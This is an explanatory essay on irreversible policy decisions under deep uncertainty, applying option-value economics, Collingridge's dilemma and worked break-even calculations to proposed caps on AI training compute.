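# Irreversible policy decisions under deep uncertainty about technology

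## What makes a technology policy irreversible, and what makes uncertainty deep?

A policy decision is irreversible when nobody can undo it, or when undoing it takes so much money or time that the decision may no longer have been worth making. Uncertainty is deep when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or what those outcomes are worth. Decisions about new technologies often involve both. For example, a government that lets a technology spread may find decades later that the economy cannot do without it. If it forbids the technology instead, it may never learn what benefits it gave up.

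Economists and decision theorists have studied irreversible choices under uncertainty since the 1970s, mostly for dams, nuclear power and climate change. In 2026 the most pressing case is artificial intelligence, where the question is whether governments should now cap the computing power that companies may use to train AI systems, when nobody can say what larger systems would do.

Researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed several answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on large training runs, possibly for decades. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's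 *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has its rules in place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants laws that slow the leading developers down. *People must remain in control of the future*, from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could change as safety techniques improve. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, would have governments build up their ability to regulate while restricting very little for now.

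### What a compute cap would limit

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. These calculations adjust the model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numerical values, until the model performs well. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called inference and takes much less computation. Computation for both is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this total as a key determinant of what a model can do. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at any given time.

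A compute cap is a legal or physical limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Most proposals target training because it is easier to detect. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The draft treaty would legally cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. In October 2026, a group of university researchers proposed a physical cap called the "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher in the group, spoke of a pause of maybe ten years in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

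Choosing a limit on the compute used to train an AI model is largely guesswork. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them name a training limit, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Two models that anyone could download in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The strictest limit is below both of these, while the loosest would permit a training run about 200 times the size of gpt-oss-120B's. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they set their limit low for that reason.

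A fixed cap on computing power also permits more capability over time, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of computing power yields, rises as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A thousandfold reduction, equal to the gap between the strictest and loosest caps, would take a little over six years at the slow rate and about twenty months at the fast rate.

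Most of these proposals are meant to prevent or control superintelligence, which usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Scher and colleagues use the word in about that sense in their treaty. Sanders and Casar use a much wider definition, which covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their law would therefore ban an AI that only equalled people in many fields, even though it would not be superintelligent in the treaty's sense. How much a ban rules out depends heavily on its definition of superintelligence, which legislators have to write before the systems exist.

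### Degrees of irreversibility

Very few decisions are strictly impossible to undo, so it is more useful to ask how hard they would be to undo. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who wrote mainly in the 1980s, offered a way to measure this. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy once the decision proves mistaken, and he paid equal attention to the time needed to discover and correct the mistake (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

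A third measure of irreversibility, besides the cost of undoing a decision and the time this takes, is the probability that anybody will undo it. Suppose a legislature bans a technology, and evidence after five years shows that the ban is needless. If the legislature then has an even chance of repealing the ban in any given year, the ban lasts two more years on average, or seven in total. If the yearly chance is one in twenty, it lasts twenty more on average, or twenty-five in total. This difference can arise even if the two laws have identical wording and cost the same to repeal.

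Barnett applies a rougher scale to AI. He lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI later, and grades four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. He considers the political influence of AI companies reversible, the spread of AI chips to places that no government tracks difficult to reverse, and both progress in algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. The grades are his judgement, with no estimate of cost or years, and he works at the same institute that drafted the treaty. The ordering is still plausible because it follows from the kind of obstacle to reversing each development.

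Some obstacles to reversing a policy are physical. Once a pathogen has escaped from a laboratory and spread through a population, no law or budget can recall it. Model weights are similarly hard to recall. Those of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and Barnett argues that a state could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had. Restricting a technology can also do physically irreversible harm, as when patients die because a ban delayed a medical treatment.

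Other obstacles are economic: unrecoverable capital and skills that decay without practice. Collingridge's warning signs included long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power stations, high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. A hardwired pause would share some of these features. Under the proposal in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the existing training chips would leave service once inference-only chips were plentiful. Governments that later wanted to resume training would first have to convert the factories and rebuild the stock of chips. This would make it harder to cheat on the pause, but also harder to undo it if it proved to be a mistake.

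Lock-in occurs when a policy or technology persists because leaving it has become costly, even if people would no longer choose it. Its causes are usually economic. Collingridge described one way forecasts can lead to lock-in, which he called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build large power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more. Demand grows as the planners expected, and building still more stations looks like the cautious choice. The forecast comes true partly because the planners acted on it, which makes their error very hard for them to see.

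Political obstacles arise when undoing a decision is cheap and quick in principle but the people with the power to do it do not agree. A bill's wording can create such an obstacle. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, would halt the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would end only when such legislation "expressly terminates the moratorium". Any later Congress could pass that legislation, but the halt has no end date, so a single unwilling chamber could keep it in force indefinitely. Political obstacles also arise without a ban, because support for restraining AI may decline as households and firms come to depend on it. Barnett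 rates that development as difficult to reverse.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

A life insurer does not know when any one customer will die, but it has mortality tables for millions of people and can set a premium that will almost certainly cover its claims. Decision theorists call this risk, meaning that the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from true uncertainty, in which the probabilities are unknown too.

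The standard definition of deep uncertainty comes from the research organisation RAND. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the models that describe how the main forces interact, the probability distributions for the key variables, or the value of the alternative outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses almost the same wording. Uncertainty is deep if any one of these is unknown or disputed, and for the compute cap all three are.

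A cap on training assumes a model in which dangerous capability comes mainly from large training runs. Yet developers can also make an AI system more capable by letting it run for longer on each problem, as present "reasoning" models do, and if that became the main route, a training cap would miss much of the danger. On probabilities, Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They also cite Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei, who put it at 10 to 25%. Unlike an insurer's estimates, these can't be based on past cases, because there have been no earlier superintelligences. Amodei himself objects to treating the odds as fixed, since they depend on how companies build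 AI and how governments regulate it. If he is right, policymakers can't settle the probability before choosing a policy, because their choice will affect it.

Better estimates would not settle the disagreement about the cap, because two people could agree on every probability and still weigh the outcomes differently. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Amodei gives great weight to AI's potential to improve medicine and reduce poverty, and to the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

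Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy tuned to a best-guess forecast may fail when events differ from the forecast, as they do over long periods. This hardly matters if the policy is easy to undo, because a government can correct it as it learns. If the policy is irreversible but the odds are known, the government can at least calculate the risks. The hard cases are decisions that are difficult to reverse and for which nobody knows the odds. In those cases, it may be valuable to keep the choice open until more is known, a benefit economists call quasi-option value.

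### Collingridge's dilemma

Delaying a decision keeps options open only if they will still be available later, and Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives a reason to doubt that they will. While a technology is young, society could still control it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA law review article, restates the problem as a tension between knowledge and control. People learn what a technology does by using it widely, but wide use also creates the companies, workers and customers who will resist attempts to control it.

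*Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that the dilemma holds only partly in practice. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the worst example of it, but the record since then has been far better than people feared in the 1970s. Projections put the eventual cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster at about 4,000, in addition to some 35 people who died soon after the accident. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. A country that gave up reactors out of caution and burned coal instead could easily have lost more lives than it saved. The article also finds that regulators have usually caught up with pollution from new products, because the underlying chemistry was familiar. However, it counts catching up late as success only where the environment can recover and nothing collapses in the meantime.

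AI's risks are hard to understand, but the conditions for controlling them are unusually good. The article names diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and few technologies, if any, seem to fit that description better than AI. But nuclear power proved manageable partly because the danger was concentrated in a small number of facilities, and the same is true of frontier AI for now. Barnett points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. He expects the hardware to spread unless governments intervene.

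Some philosophers doubt that Collingridge found a true dilemma; *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that one can do justice to both sides of his problem. Collingridge did not think the situation hopeless either. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer options with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, and to avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. The last piece of advice counts against a sweeping permanent ban on superintelligence just as much as against a headlong race to build it.

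Collingridge's reasoning about technologies also applies to the laws that restrict them. When a ban is new, nobody knows what benefits it will prevent. Later its supporters, its enforcement agency and the industries that grew up under its protection may all want to keep it, and the ban may prevent anyone from producing the evidence that would show it was a mistake. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo useful AI and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. Winter and Bullock note that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early, or miss the time for effective rules if they act too late. When restricting a technology and proceeding with it can each close off later choices, the decision involves opposing irreversibilities, and a government cannot keep its options open just by doing nothing.

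## Why can it pay to wait before an irreversible step?

The easiest case to analyse is one where only one of the options is irreversible. A government that floods a valley behind a dam cannot bring the valley back, but if it leaves the valley alone, it can still flood it next year. Economists showed in the 1970s that this asymmetry gives waiting a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The size of that value depends on what people can learn in the meantime.

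### The irreversibility effect

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis averages a project's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and recommends the project if the average is positive. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this method overrates irreversible projects when better information is on its way. The French economist Claude Henry published the same finding that year and called it the irreversibility effect. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, still went on replacing uncertain benefits with their averages.

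Fisher and Hanemann (1985) set out a simple version of the model in *Quasi-Option Value*. A planner can develop a piece of land now or later, and development is permanent. Developing now brings a known gain, G, in the first period. In the second period, developed land brings a benefit with probability p and a loss, L, with probability 1 − p. The planner learns which just before the second period starts.

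A planner who waits will develop only if the news is good. After good news the land is developed under either strategy, so the size of the later benefit does not affect the choice between developing now and waiting. The strategies differ only in the early gain, G, and in what happens after bad news. The planner should therefore develop now only if G is greater than (1 − p) × L, the expected loss from being stuck with a mistake.

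Ben Bernanke found a similar rule for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980): a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which are then "balanced against costs in the usual way". So despite the irreversibility effect, the planner should go ahead if the early gain is large enough.

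### A worked example

Suppose a new technology has a 95% chance of being safe and a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, it is worth 100 to society. If it is dangerous, it does permanent harm worth 1,000. Waiting reduces the benefit by 10 if the technology is safe, because people go without it for a while, and loses nothing if it is dangerous.

| Choice | Result if safe (95%) | Result if dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
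|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then proceed | 90 | −1,000 | 35.5 |
| Never proceed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Proceeding now is worth 95 − 50 = 45, so a government that thinks it must choose now or never will proceed. A government that waits and learns the truth will use the technology only if it is safe, which is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If the government waits and learns nothing, it will still proceed, because proceeding is then worth 35.5, which is better than zero. However, the delay will have reduced the value of proceeding, and the government will still run the whole risk.

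The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, or 85.5 − 35.5 = 50. This equals the expected harm that the government could avoid by learning, which is 5% of 1,000.

In practice the government can't be sure that it will learn anything. If it has a chance λ of discovering the truth while it waits, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50λ. Going ahead is worth 45, so waiting is better only if λ is greater than 0.19. The delay itself loses 9.5 in expected value, but it gives the government a chance λ of avoiding an expected harm of 50, and 9.5 is 19% of 50.

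Evidence is rarely conclusive, but the same arithmetic applies to an imperfect test. If the government can use the delay to run a test that every safe technology passes, the test has to detect more than 19% of dangerous technologies to be worth the wait. If it also wrongly fails one safe technology in ten, it has to detect more than about 36%, because rejecting safe technologies loses their benefits.

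The threshold depends heavily on the probability of danger. If that probability is 2% instead of 5%, the required chance of learning the truth rises from 19% to 49%. Below about 1%, waiting isn't worthwhile even if the government is certain to learn the truth. At 10%, proceeding uninformed has a negative expected value, so the government should hold back whether or not it expects to learn anything. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about whether to wait, even if they agree on everything else.

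Even enormous expected benefits count against waiting only to the extent that waiting loses some of them. If the technology were worth 1,000 when safe and delay still reduced that value by only 10, the threshold would stay at 19%. But delaying something very valuable usually loses a lot. If delay lost a tenth of the 1,000, the expected loss would be 95, far more than the 50 that learning could save.

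Irreversibility matters just as much to the result. If the government could proceed now and withdraw the technology before it did any harm, proceeding would be worth 95 and waiting only 85.5. The example also assumes the government will lift its restriction as soon as it learns the technology is safe. If it doesn't, waiting is worth less.

### What quasi-option value measures

Arrow and Fisher called their concept "quasi-option" value because economists already used "option value" for a premium that depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome. As the OECD points out, it requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

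Quasi-option value can be zero but never negative, because somebody who chooses after seeing the evidence can always make the choice they would have made without it. It equals E[max(proceed, refrain)] − max(E[proceed], E[refrain]), where E is the expected value and both terms assume that the decision-maker has waited. The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued that it could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. In the example, a government that waits with only a 10% chance of learning loses 4.5 on average compared with proceeding now.

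Fisher and Hanemann did agree with Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a correct analysis, not something anyone can estimate separately and then feed into it. If an advocate of caution about a new technology has already worked out what a government would do after each possible discovery, adding a further premium for keeping options open would count the same benefit twice.

Michael Hanemann clarified what kind of value this is. Fisher summarises his reading as a conditional value of information, meaning the value of learning about the future given that one has not taken the irreversible step. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that this differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole, although one bounds the other. It also identified an important complication, which is that some of the results need changing when development can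 be partial.

Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), compare a firm's opportunity to invest to a call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose that a firm can build a factory for a fixed sum, and that the price of the factory's product will rise or fall next year and then stay at its new level. If the firm builds now and the price falls, it can't recover the money. If it waits, it misses a year's sales but can avoid building a factory that loses money. Building now gives up the option to wait, and the value of that option is part of the factory's cost.

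Dixit and Pindyck measure the option's value by comparing a decision-maker who can wait and learn with one who must choose now or never. In the example, the difference is 85.5 − 45 = 40.5, which is 9.5 less than the quasi-option value of 50. This gap is the expected cost of delay without learning, which only Dixit and Pindyck's measure deducts. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2005) found flaws in his proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*.

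The distinction affects how much to spend on research. Suppose the government can learn the truth only by paying for a research programme. If it is going to wait anyway, the programme is worth up to 50. If it would otherwise proceed at once, it should pay no more than 40.5, because it would also bear the delay.

Quasi-option value is also easy to misuse as a decision rule. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that a project should go ahead now only if its value exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the value of being able to do the project later with no new information. In the version of the example with a 2% danger, suppose that waiting is certain to reveal the truth. The quasi-option value is 20 and the chance to proceed later without new information is worth 68.2, so waiting is worth 88.2. Proceeding now is worth 78, so the government should wait. Comparing 78 with the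 quasi-option value alone would wrongly favor proceeding.

### When better information favours a bolder first step

The example offers only two choices, and proceeding is completely irreversible. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved that in such cases, if waiting is right for a decision-maker who expects to learn little before the next decision, it is also right for one who starts with the same beliefs but expects to learn more.

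Many decisions are matters of degree, and the result can fail for these. It holds in one of Epstein's cases, in which a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it makes sense to pave now. But Epstein also considered a person dividing their wealth between spending now and saving. Saving is the flexible choice, because money spent is gone. Better information about future returns gives this person a reason to save more, because they can use the savings better. It also makes them better off in the future, which is a reason to spend more today.

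Which reason is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. If relative risk aversion is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to somebody who is twice as rich. If it is 2, the pound is worth a quarter as much. Epstein found that the prospect of better information increases saving when relative risk aversion is below 1, reduces it when it is above 1 and has no effect at exactly 1. He also found that earlier news about prices can lead a firm that has to order machinery before it hires workers to order more machinery or less, depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines.

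Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, applied this reasoning to environmental policy. In their model, society consumes something that may turn out to be toxic, and the eventual damage depends on how much has built up, as with carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They asked whether the prospect of better science should make society consume less today. They meant this to test the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage.

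To answer this, they compare two features of people's preferences. If v is the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′, measures how strongly they dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence, −v‴/v″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them set something aside, as when someone with an insecure job saves more.

Better science will help society choose its later consumption well, so society can expect to be better off and has less reason to limit consumption now. This wealth effect grows with risk aversion. But society will also consume more after good scientific news and less after bad, which makes its future consumption more variable as seen from today. Prudent people respond to that variability by consuming less now. Gollier and colleagues proved that the prospect of better science reduces consumption today only if prudence is at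 least twice risk aversion.

For economists' most common utility functions, risk aversion at consumption x is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, where γ is relative risk aversion. Prudence is then more than twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1, the same threshold Epstein found for saving. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, which fall on both sides of that threshold. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees the result only for a particular family of utility functions, for small risks, or for risks with just two possible levels of severity.

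These results don't yet depend on irreversibility, which Gollier and colleagues then added through a rule that society can't remove the toxic stock faster than it decays naturally. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, they compared a society that expected no news with one that expected news to shift the odds of severe damage from even to 70:30 in either direction. The prospect of news cut current consumption from 10 to 4 without the irreversibility rule, and to below 2 with it. With γ at 2, the wealth effect and the irreversibility effect worked in opposite directions, and better information sometimes raised current consumption even though the damage was irreversible.

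A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. This is consistent with Epstein's saver, since high risk aversion goes with this unwillingness in his model.

These objections matter for a compute cap, because a government has to choose how high to set it, but they don't apply to a single all-or-nothing step, such as releasing a pathogen or the weights of a dangerous model. The prospect of learning more doesn't automatically justify a lower cap. A low cap might still be right because the expected harm is large, but its supporters would have to argue for that directly.

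### Learning that comes only with use

Waiting helps only if people can gain the relevant knowledge without the technology. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, in which the development itself produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a structure under the seabed off California holds oil worth extracting, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the forest. Independent learning still takes money and effort, so waiting alone may produce no knowledge.

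If people can learn about a technology only by using it, the case for some use becomes stronger. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this, but said it was an empirical question whether use is the only way to learn and how much use it takes. They thought learning without development was more common in environmental decisions, because the main uncertainty was usually about what development would destroy, which scientists could study separately.

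The best choice can depend on how much a technology must be used to learn whether it is dangerous. Suppose that waiting alone reveals nothing in the worked example, but that a trial at one-hundredth of full scale reveals whether the technology is dangerous and, if it is, does one-hundredth of the harm. Leaving aside any benefits from the trial itself, and assuming that it takes as long as the original delay, the trial is worth 85.5 − 0.5 = 85. This is far better than proceeding at full scale or waiting without learning anything. The trial would still be better than proceeding at once if it did up to 81% of the full harm. But if even the smallest informative trial did all of the harm, as when one escaped pathogen is enough to start a pandemic, the trial would be worth only 35.5.

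Collingridge's dilemma is largely a problem of dependent learning, but AI involves both dependent and independent learning. During a pause on large training runs, researchers could still study existing models, improve their methods for detecting deception and test safeguards. They could not observe abilities that appear only in larger models, or how a whole economy adapts to them. Over a long pause, researchers could therefore learn most of what they can without larger models, while the other questions remained open. Further waiting would then delay any benefits without adding knowledge, and a government that wanted to learn more would have to consider small, closely watched steps. Economists have since studied such steps in models of regulation that include both kinds of learning.

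## What if both the ban and the technology are hard to undo?

The worked example assumed that a government lifts its restriction as soon as it learns that the technology is safe. If the restriction might stay in place anyway, waiting is no longer the reversible choice, and the argument for keeping options open applies both to restricting the technology and to allowing it. Climate economists studied this problem in the 1990s, because cutting greenhouse gas emissions and letting them continue both have lasting consequences.

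### The debate over climate policy

Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13 to 18% of the carbon dioxide people emit will remain in the air for several thousand years. That is a reason to cut emissions early. But cutting them means fitting power stations with new equipment or scrapping machines that still work, and the money spent can't be recovered if the damage from warming turns out to be mild. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, noted that low-emission investments could become "stranded" if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

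Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed both effects together. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less now, to avoid permanent damage, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control, to avoid wasting the capital. Robert Pindyck summarises Kolstad's results in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998). If pollution control has no sunk costs, faster learning means lower emissions today, as Arrow and Fisher's work would suggest. If some of its cost is sunk, faster learning can either raise or lower today's emissions.

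Some economists had argued that governments should cut emissions more now if they expected better information later. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions for this conclusion, so his theorem cannot settle the question. When they added learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model, expecting better information justified smaller cuts now for most of the values they tried.

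These results depend partly on what counts as irreversible. In Kolstad's model and the Ulphs', irreversibility means that emissions can't fall below zero. Past emissions then restrict a society only if bad news would make it want to take gas back out of the air. Narain and Fisher treated the gas as irreversible if it does not decay, and they let the risk of catastrophe grow with the amount in the atmosphere. They found that the build-up of gas affected the best rate of emissions more strongly than sunk capital did. But nobody in their model can act on new information, so their result concerns lasting damage rather than the value of waiting to learn. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, report that sunk costs often have the larger effect.

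Pindyck asked when a government should act. In his main example, a policy costs $2 billion, all of it sunk, and ends emissions of a pollutant for good. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and that figure fluctuates unpredictably. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would adopt the policy once the damage reached $16 a ton. Allowing for uncertainty doubles the trigger to $32, so the government should wait. (*A remark on R.S. Pindyck* later found a mistake in his solution for damage that rises with the square of the pollution, but confirmed the simpler solution behind these figures.)

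In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means more delay, because adopting the policy commits society to lower emissions forever, while waiting a little longer commits it only to a little more pollution. He conceded that it may be extreme to treat all of a policy's costs as sunk. For AI, waiting could also be the harder choice to undo. A one-year cap that really ends after a year delays progress by a year, whereas publishing the weights of a dangerous model for a single day could be permanent.

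Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, used a simpler model to show how easily the answer changes. The damage is equally likely to be $10 or $30 per ton each year. The government can spend $2 billion on the policy now, or it can wait ten years, learn which figure is right, and adopt the policy only if the damage is high.

| Version of the example | Value of waiting minus value of acting now |
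|---|---|
| Original figures | +$0.09 billion |
| The pollutant decays half as fast | −$0.16 billion |
| The damage will be $0 or $40 per ton | +$0.51 billion |
| The government can reverse the policy and recover 90% of its cost | −$0.10 billion |

In the third row, the worst outcome is worse, yet the case for waiting is stronger, which may seem odd. If the damage proves high, the government ends up with the policy whether it waited or not. Waiting helps it avoid regret only if the damage proves low, which in this version means no damage. Pindyck called this a "good news principle".

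The last row matters most for technology bans. The government did better to wait when it could recover none of the cost and better to act when it could recover 90%, with the switch at about 75%. A reversible policy is therefore easier to justify early, even if the evidence for it is no stronger.

The case for waiting has a similar weakness, because Pindyck assumed that the government would act on bad news when it came. On his original figures, a 15% chance that it would not act is enough to make acting now the better choice. Alistair Ulph told Times Higher Education in the 1990s that nobody really knew whether global warming was real, and that later prevention would cost less than people then thought. Scientists have since established that warming is real, but global emissions kept rising for decades.

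### Adding the chance of repeal

Suppose that in the worked example (a 5% chance of danger, a benefit of 100, a harm of 1,000 and a delay cost of 10), the government imposes a compute cap and is certain to learn whether the technology is dangerous while the cap is in force. If the technology is dangerous, the cap stays and prevents the harm. If the technology is safe, the government lifts the cap with probability q, the chance of repeal. Otherwise the cap stays for good and society gets nothing.

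The cap is then worth 0.95 × 90 × q, or 85.5q. Proceeding at once is worth 45, so the cap is better only if q is greater than about 53%. Even a government that expects to learn everything it needs to know should reject the cap if it thinks the chance of repeal is below that.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let p be the probability that the technology is dangerous, L the harm it does if it is, G its benefit if it is safe, and D the part of that benefit lost through delay. (Fisher and Hanemann's model used p and G for other things.) Proceeding is worth (1 − p)G − pL, and the cap is worth (1 − p)q(G − D). The two are equal when

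pL = (1 − p)[(1 − q)G + qD]

The left side is the expected harm that the cap prevents. The right side is the expected loss from capping a technology that turns out to be safe. In that case society loses the whole benefit, G, if the cap stays, and only D if the government lifts it. The cap is better when the left side is larger.

With the example's values for L, G and D, the danger needed to justify the cap depends on q as follows.

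| Chance of repeal, q | Probability of danger above which the cap is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% |
| 0.75 | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% |
| 0.25 | 7.2% |
| 0 | 9.1% |

The cap is justified if the danger is above 9.1%, even if nobody ever lifts it, and unjustified if the danger is below 1.0%, even if repeal is certain. Between those figures, the answer also depends on the prospects for repeal. Two people who both put the danger at 3% should disagree about the cap if one expects prompt repeal and the other thinks repeal is no more likely than not.

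Even a small doubt that a cap will be repealed greatly raises the danger needed to justify it. If the chance of repeal falls from 100% to 90%, the danger needed nearly doubles, because a permanent cap loses ten times as much as one that only causes delay.

Governments may also lift a needless cap late instead of never. Suppose, for illustration, that society loses 3% of the technology's remaining value for each year the cap stays after evidence shows it is needless. If the legislature has an even chance of repealing the cap each year, society keeps about 94% of the value on average, which is equivalent to a q of 0.94. If the yearly chance is one in twenty, society keeps about 62%, and the cap is still just worth having. It stops being worth having when the yearly chance falls below about one in twenty-nine. The real figures depend on the technology and on how governments have treated past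 bans.

### What the break-even rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the government will learn the truth, and the case for a cap is weaker if it might not. If the government has only a chance λ of learning the truth, and keeps the cap when it learns nothing, the cap is worth 85.5λq. That is 54.7 when λ and q are both 80%, which still beats proceeding, but 41.9 when both are 70%, which does not. λ and q are also likely to fall together, since ambiguous evidence makes it easier for a ban's supporters to resist repeal.

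The rule also treats proceeding as completely irreversible. If a government that went ahead had an even chance of noticing the danger and withdrawing the technology in time, the expected harm would fall from 50 to 25. Proceeding would then be worth 70, and the cap would be worthwhile only if its chance of repeal were above 82%. If the chance of a timely withdrawal were above 81%, the cap would not be worthwhile even if repeal were certain.

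Rivals who keep developing the technology reduce the harm that a cap can prevent. If they halve it, the danger needed to justify the cap roughly doubles, to 2.0% if repeal is certain, 9.9% if q is 0.5 and 16.7% if q is 0. Rivals can also reduce what a country loses by imposing a cap, because their experience may show whether the technology is safe, and their success would put pressure on the legislature to lift a needless cap. But a country that has fallen behind may face new dangers from them. On balance, these effects weaken the case for a cap in one country much more than the case for a worldwide cap of the kind Scher and colleagues propose.

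Harm that comes in degrees can change the answer in either direction. If the harm grows slowly and visibly, people can stop before the worst of it, which favours proceeding. If the same average harm includes a small chance of far worse harm, anyone who dislikes large risks has more reason to support a cap.

Caps can also vary in strictness, which often strengthens the case for a mild one. G should include only the benefits that the cap blocks. If a narrower cap prevented the same harm but blocked benefits of 30 instead of 100, it would be worth having at a 5% danger even if nobody ever lifted it, because on average it would block 28.5 in benefits and prevent 50 in harm. Pindyck found something similar when he let the government choose how far to cut emissions. It was better to wait if the first ton cost $4,000 to eliminate, but better to start cutting at once if it cost $1,000.

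### Would this reasoning have delayed the industrial revolution?

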